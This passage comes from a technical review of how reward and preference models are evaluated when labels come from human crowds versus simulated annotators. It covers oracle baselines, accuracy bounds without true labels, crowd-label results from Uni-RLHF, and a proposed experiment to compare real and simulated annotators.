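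Zhu and colleagues trained their model on the share of designers who preferred each image instead of on the majority's choice. This leads to the last substitute, the full distribution of votes. The oracle baseline then trains on vote shares, as described earlier, and researchers can score it by log loss on votes it hasn't seen. The lowest possible average log loss for a pair is its entropy,

−p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p).

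In the example with 60% clear pairs and 40% close ones, a model that predicts every share correctly has a log loss of 0.46. A model that gives the favourite a 78% chance in every pair has the same accuracy, 78%, but a log loss of 0.53, because it doesn't distinguish the clear pairs from the close ones.

Vote shares are also imprecise unless each pair gets many votes. With five votes on a pair that people split 60–40, the observed share has a standard error of 22 points. Small panels also make people look more united than they are. If 90% of people prefer one answer, five votes will be unanimous 59% of the time, and the entropy calculated from a unanimous vote is zero. A log-loss ceiling calculated directly from five votes per pair would therefore be impossible to reach. Training the oracle baseline on some of the votes and testing it on the rest avoids this.

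### Bounds without any true labels

If each pair has a correct answer but nobody knows it, agreement can still be used to bound how accurate people and models are. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives an upper bound on the annotators' average accuracy and a lower bound on a model's accuracy. If the model's lower bound is above the annotators' upper bound, the model must be more accurate than the average annotator.

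The upper bound extends the argument used earlier for the ophthalmologists, that two annotators agree whenever both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that an annotator is at least as likely as usual to be right when another one is, which makes sense if some items are easier than others. The probability that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs of annotators gives

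average accuracy of annotators ≤ √(average agreement).

Strictly, the average must include each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. Leaving this out gives a tighter approximation, which Xu and colleagues use for their main comparisons.

For the model, they use its agreement with the annotators' combined label, such as the majority vote:

agreement with the combined label ≤ accuracy of the model.

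A model's test score against combined human labels is a lower bound on its accuracy if, on items where the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true label as any particular wrong one. On those items, it then matches the combined label no more often than it gives the true one, so its overall score is no higher than its accuracy.

Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on 200 generated images for which they knew the answers. Ten Mechanical Turk workers named the most common colour or shape in each image. Workers were right about the colour 83.6% of the time, and 85.0% when another worker was right. For shapes, the figures were 54.2% and 58.6%. The assumption about the models also held in all four tests. It held only narrowly for a weak model identifying shapes, which gave the true label on 58% of the items that the combined label got wrong.

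They then applied the bounds to published language models on three test sets. The models date from 2020 or earlier, so the results are of little use for judging current systems, but they show how the method works.

| Task | Upper bound for average annotator | Best model's lower bound | Confidence that the model is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 5 classes | 66.0% | 59.1% | None |
| Sentiment, 2 classes | 93.9% | 97.1% | 62% |
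| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87.9% | 91.9% | 99.99% |

The confidence depends on the size of the test set. The probability that an agreement rate measured on N items is too high by t or more is at most exp(−2Nt²). For an error of 2 percentage points, this bound is 23% with the 1,821 items of the two-class sentiment test and 0.03% with the 10,000 items of the sentence test.

"Superhuman" here means more accurate than the average individual annotator. A majority vote of the same annotators often meets this standard too, so a model certified as superhuman may still be less accurate than the majority vote.

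For the research reports of Lv and colleagues, the upper bound on the average expert's accuracy is √0.714, or 84.5%, assuming one report in each pair really is better. The model's 65.7% agreement with the majority is far below that, so the method can't certify the model.

The weakest assumption for preference data is the one about the model. With two options, the model must be right at least half the time on pairs that the majority gets wrong. A model trained on human choices may do much worse, because it learns the errors people share. Suppose the majority is wrong on 10% of pairs, always because it favours the longer answer, and the model copies all of those errors. If the model matches the majority on 95% of all pairs, its real accuracy is only 85%, which is 10 points below the supposed lower bound of 95%. Agreement among people, or between people and a model, can't reveal this. Xu and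 colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels to check the assumptions, which for preferences means finding some pairs whose answer someone can verify.

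## Whether results with simulated annotators carry over to people

With simulated annotators, a researcher can always measure the ceiling, because the program makes the wrong labels by altering the true ones. But the researcher also chooses the errors, so a method's distance from the ceiling may be a poor guide to how well it would do with people.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, train reward models for tasks where the value of a step depends on what happened earlier. They write that their simulated labels differ from human ones in form, sparsity and noise. When several annotators label the same items, it also matters which items they get wrong and whether they get the same ones wrong.

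### How human labels differ

Early and colleagues simulate an annotator that reports a trajectory's total reward as a number. People find it easier to compare two trajectories, or to call one good or bad. A number carries much more information than a comparison, so a method that learns from these numbers will probably come closer to a policy trained on the true reward than it would with feedback from people. Simulated comparisons are more realistic, but many simulated annotators have to pick a winner every time, and people often don't want to. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that about 26% of the judgements are ties in MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot comparisons with four annotators each.

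Human labels are sparse, covering only a small part of the data, because annotators' time costs money. With few votes per item, it is hard to tell which annotators are reliable, as the song data showed. Simulated crowds often provide 7 to 15 votes on every comparison, which makes the remaining gap to a model trained on true labels look smaller than it would be with the single label per item that many real datasets have.

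Early and colleagues tested only the third difference, noise. As they added random errors, their models got worse gradually, which gives the researchers "some confidence" that the models would work with human labels. That confidence depends on human errors being similarly random.

Human errors seem to be only partly like those in B-Pref's formula, which become rarer as the difference in reward grows. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated a comparison picked the same answer 68% of the time. If each answer is an independent draw, and a person departs from their usual choice with a fixed probability, then a repeat rate of s implies an error probability of

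(1 − √(2s − 1)) ÷ 2.

This gives error rates of 29% for pairs that people called slightly different and 15% for pairs they called much different. Errors were more common on close pairs, as the formula predicts. But a Bradley–Terry annotator who errs on 29% of close pairs would err on only about 6% of pairs with three times the difference in reward. The 15% rate looks more like the result of both Bradley–Terry errors and random reversals, although it comes from only 46 comparisons.

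Errors that annotators share are the most harmful. Suppose two crowds each have 15 annotators, and each annotator is right 70% of the time on average. In the first crowd, they make mistakes independently. In the second, a fifth of the pairs are misleading, perhaps because the worse answer is longer, and each annotator has a 90% chance of getting those wrong and a 15% chance of getting any other pair wrong.

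| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each annotator is right | 70% | 70% |
| Two annotators agree | 58% | 76% |
| Accuracy that their agreement suggests | 70% | 86% |
| Majority vote is right | 95% | 80% |

A method that infers reliability from agreement would overestimate the second crowd's reliability, and no weighting of the votes would correct the labels on the misleading pairs. In a simulation of the first crowd, majority-vote labels would be 5 points less accurate than the true labels. With the second crowd they are 20 points less accurate, and methods that use only the votes can close almost none of that gap.

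### Crowd labels for robots, games and cars

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) collected human comparisons for tasks that also have a reward function, so we can compare the two kinds of label directly. About 100 paid workers, none of whom had worked on robotics or reinforcement learning, watched pairs of clips lasting two to four seconds. The clips came from existing recordings of simulated robots, Atari games and simulated cars, with 2,000 pairs for each task. Workers received written rules and five worked examples. *Uni-RLHF* also mixed in some pairs that experts had labelled, and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. In a trial on a driving task, these steps together raised agreement with the experts to 98%.

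Yuan and colleagues then trained one reward model on the crowd's labels and another on error-free labels computed from the task's reward function. They used each reward model to score every step in the recordings, then trained a policy on the recordings and those scores. They also trained a policy directly on the task's reward function and called it the "Oracle", but the equivalent of an oracle baseline is the policy trained using the error-free labels.

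Unlike in the earlier robot experiments, the recordings are fixed, so the policy's behaviour can't affect which clips people compare.

The table shows average scores for IQL, the learning algorithm with the most consistent results, used with the simpler of two types of reward model. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 100 matches an expert policy.

| Tasks | Reward function | Error-free comparisons | Crowd comparisons |
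|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, hopping and running (9) | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Mazes (6) | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand (9) | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| All 24 | 67.2 | 62.4 | 60.0 |

Using the crowd's labels instead of error-free ones lowered the average score by about 2.5 points. About 1.5 of those points come from one hammering task, where the scores of the three runs varied so much that one run probably failed. With the other type of reward model, the drop was 1.4 points. Learning from comparisons instead of the reward function caused a larger drop, about 5 points, even when every comparison was correct.

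The results for the two other learning algorithms are more erratic. For one of them, several scores with the reward function match the IQL scores to two decimal places, as do the spreads between runs, which suggests a copying mistake.

On some tasks, policies trained on the crowd's labels did much better than those trained on error-free labels:

| Task and score | Reward function | Error-free comparisons | Crowd comparisons |
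|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, points | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Q*bert, points | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |
| Turning left at a junction, success rate | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Cruising on a three-lane road, success rate | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Avoiding cars that cut in, success rate | 85% | 81% | 80% |

The crowd's labels also came out ahead in the three other Atari games, but by less than the variation between runs.

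Judging by the simulation argument, the workers seem to have used information missing from the "true" labels. A pair's "true" label counts only the reward earned within each clip. Workers comparing clips of the walking robot were told to prefer a steady robot to one that was about to fall, even if the second had gone further. A two-second clip of Breakout may contain no points, but a person can see that the paddle is about to miss the ball. Yuan and colleagues similarly describe the computed labels as short-sighted.

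In the driving tasks, the reward function sums eight terms, including small penalties for changing lanes and taking time, but the researchers scored the finished policies by how often they succeeded. The workers' rules put reaching the goal first, so their labels may have matched the final score better than the "true" labels did.

The comparison supports replacing human annotators with a program when the annotators have clear rules and someone removes their worst labels. It is much weaker evidence about unreliable annotators, because the filter was meant to exclude them. It also can't test methods that estimate annotator reliability, because each entry in the dataset contains two clips and a label but doesn't identify the worker who gave it. Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experts' labels often disagreed with computed ones.

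### When choosing the questions stopped helping

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, used the same crowd labels to check a result from simulation. They study active learning, in which the learner selects the comparisons predicted to be most informative instead of drawing them at random. This requires a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. They compared five ways of representing that uncertainty, including their own method, PreferenceEKF, on 12 tasks. Each learner started with 8 labelled comparisons and could receive up to 60 more.

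The simulated annotator followed the Bradley–Terry model and got roughly 5% to 15% of the comparisons wrong. With its labels, active learning (choosing which questions to ask) clearly helped three of the five methods. PreferenceEKF gained only a little from it, which could well be chance, and Dropout did slightly worse with it. With the crowd's labels, active learning helped none of the five methods, and none of them predicted the crowd's choices well.

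Zhou and Biyik think the likely reason is that people in the crowd have different preferences, which a model of one annotator can't represent. They didn't test this explanation, and there are reasons to doubt it. The workers followed detailed rules, and the researchers had filtered the workers' labels for agreement with experts. Policies trained on all 2,000 labels also did nearly as well as policies trained on error-free ones, so most of the labels probably reflect a common standard.

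Other explanations are at least as plausible:

- **Fewer questions to choose from.** With simulated labels, the learner picked its questions from 150,000 pairs. The crowd had labelled only 2,000 pairs per task, so there were fewer very informative ones to find.
- **Errors in the test labels.** The score was the average log-likelihood of held-out labels, which is closer to zero for better predictions. If 10% of the test labels are reversed at random, even a model that knows every true preference can't average better than −0.33. In one series of runs with simulated labels, PreferenceEKF scored between −0.22 and −0.29.
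- **Judgements that the reward model can't express.** The model gives each moment a score and adds the scores up. Early and colleagues point to psychological research in which people give extra weight to the best or worst moment of an experience and to how it ends.

A small experiment by Yuan and colleagues fits the first explanation. They tested three ways of choosing pairs and collected 100 new crowd labels for each, so the choice wasn't limited to pairs that already had labels. On a hopping task, the policy scored 63.3 when they chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed, and 42.8 when they chose at random. But this is one task with three runs. They also report a second task, but two of its three scores are identical to scores from other experiments in the paper, so it is safer to ignore.

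A researcher could easily test the mixed-preference explanation by giving two groups of simulated annotators different goals, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the advantage of choosing questions disappears.

### Who gave which label

To test a reliability method on people, researchers need to know who gave each label and need several people to have labelled the same comparison, but few preference datasets offer both.

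| Dataset | Annotator of each label known | People per item |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | No | 1 per prompt |
| PRISM | Yes | 1 per prompt |
| HelpSteer2 | No | 3 to 5 |
| MultiPref | Yes | 4 per comparison |
| Community Alignment | Yes | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The entry for HelpSteer2 follows *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), which found only averaged scores without annotator identities, although Zhang and colleagues were able to study the dataset's individual judgements. Suitable data are scarce. For example, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed the share of people who preferred each answer, but one of its four datasets has a single labeller for most comparisons, and the "votes" in another came from several reward models.

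MultiPref is the most suitable of the five datasets for testing crowd methods. Each of its 10,461 comparisons has labels from two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts. The 227 annotators gave about 184 labels each on average, enough to measure how often someone agrees with the others to within about 4 percentage points. *ResponseRank* groups the comparisons by annotator but trains on one randomly chosen label per comparison, to imitate ordinary data collection.

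Jha compared MultiPref's crowdworkers with its experts. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha takes this as evidence that it matters whom a developer hires. But random errors alone could produce the same figure. Leaving ties aside, suppose all four annotators are right 82% of the time and err independently. When both pairs are unanimous, they will pick opposite winners in about 9% of cases. To tell the two explanations apart, one could regroup the annotators into two pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker, and see whether opposite verdicts become rarer.

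Differences between crowd and expert annotators could still matter when evaluating an aggregation method. Jha had three language models judge a sample of the comparisons, and all three agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 points. In Chhan and colleagues' simulated crowds, the spectral rule mostly beat majority vote by no more than 4 points. The choice of whose majority counts as the truth may therefore affect a score as much as the choice of aggregation method.

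Jha didn't test any method that weights annotators by reliability, so these figures don't measure how much such a method would improve on majority vote. The room for improvement is limited with four votes. If no annotator declares a tie, weighting can change the outcome only when the vote splits 2–2 or when one annotator outweighs the other three combined.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a much larger dataset of about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries, with a median of 67 per person. Having ten or more people per prompt would help reliability methods a lot, provided they saw the same candidate answers. But the answers were generated to express different values, in order to study how preferences vary, so a method that gave dissenters less weight would discard the variation the dataset was meant to record.

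### What simulation does better

Early and colleagues defend simulated labels mainly because they allow large-scale testing. This is a strong argument for robots that learn while comparisons are coming in, because testing five methods ten times each on three tasks would require 150 rounds of human labelling. Another laboratory can also reproduce simulated annotators exactly, whereas a newly recruited crowd would consist of different people.

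Simulation also lets researchers change one thing at a time. Lee and colleagues gave each simulated annotator a single fault, so they could see that occasional reversed answers did more harm than skipped questions. In a real crowd the faults occur together, and Zhou and Biyik's result is especially hard to interpret because the annotators, the number of available questions and the quality of the test labels all changed at once.

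Simulated annotators are especially useful for showing when a method must fail. In one task designed by Early and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for reaching treasure only if it has collected a key first. A reward model that sees only the agent's current position can't learn this, however many labels it gets. In a simpler test, where each step can turn a dial that multiplies the rewards, the mean squared error in predicting total reward was 5.49 for a model without memory and 0.11 for one with memory. TriTrust also failed in every run with three adversaries and one reliable annotator. Researchers don't need to recruit people to confirm that these failures happen under those conditions, but only data from people can show how common the conditions are.

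Success in simulation is weaker evidence. It shows that a method can work if annotators err in the way that the program does.

### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would give real and simulated annotators the same comparisons, and measure the gap recovered with each. It could use the recordings of Yuan and colleagues:

1. Choose 2,000 pairs of clips from a task with a known reward function. Compute the true label from the reward within the clips, and again with the next few seconds included, since people may anticipate a fall.
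2. Have seven people label every pair, record who gave each label, and don't filter anyone out. Repeat some pairs to measure how consistent each person is.
3. Build a simulated copy of each person, with the same overall error rate and the same tendency to err on close pairs, and have it label the same pairs.
4. Train on the true labels, on majority vote and on the output of each aggregation method, once with the human votes and once with the simulated ones.

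If the methods recover similar shares of the gap with simulated and human votes, the simulation is good enough for that type of task. If they recover less with human votes, the researchers can look for the cause by shuffling each person's errors among pairs with similar differences in reward. This keeps each person's error rate the same, but people no longer tend to make mistakes on the same pairs. If the methods then do as well as they did in simulation, the shared mistakes caused the shortfall.

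The same design would work for chatbots if the questions had checkable answers. For the robots, seven people each labelling 2,000 pairs would make 14,000 judgements. At 15 seconds per judgement, that is about 58 hours of work for one task.
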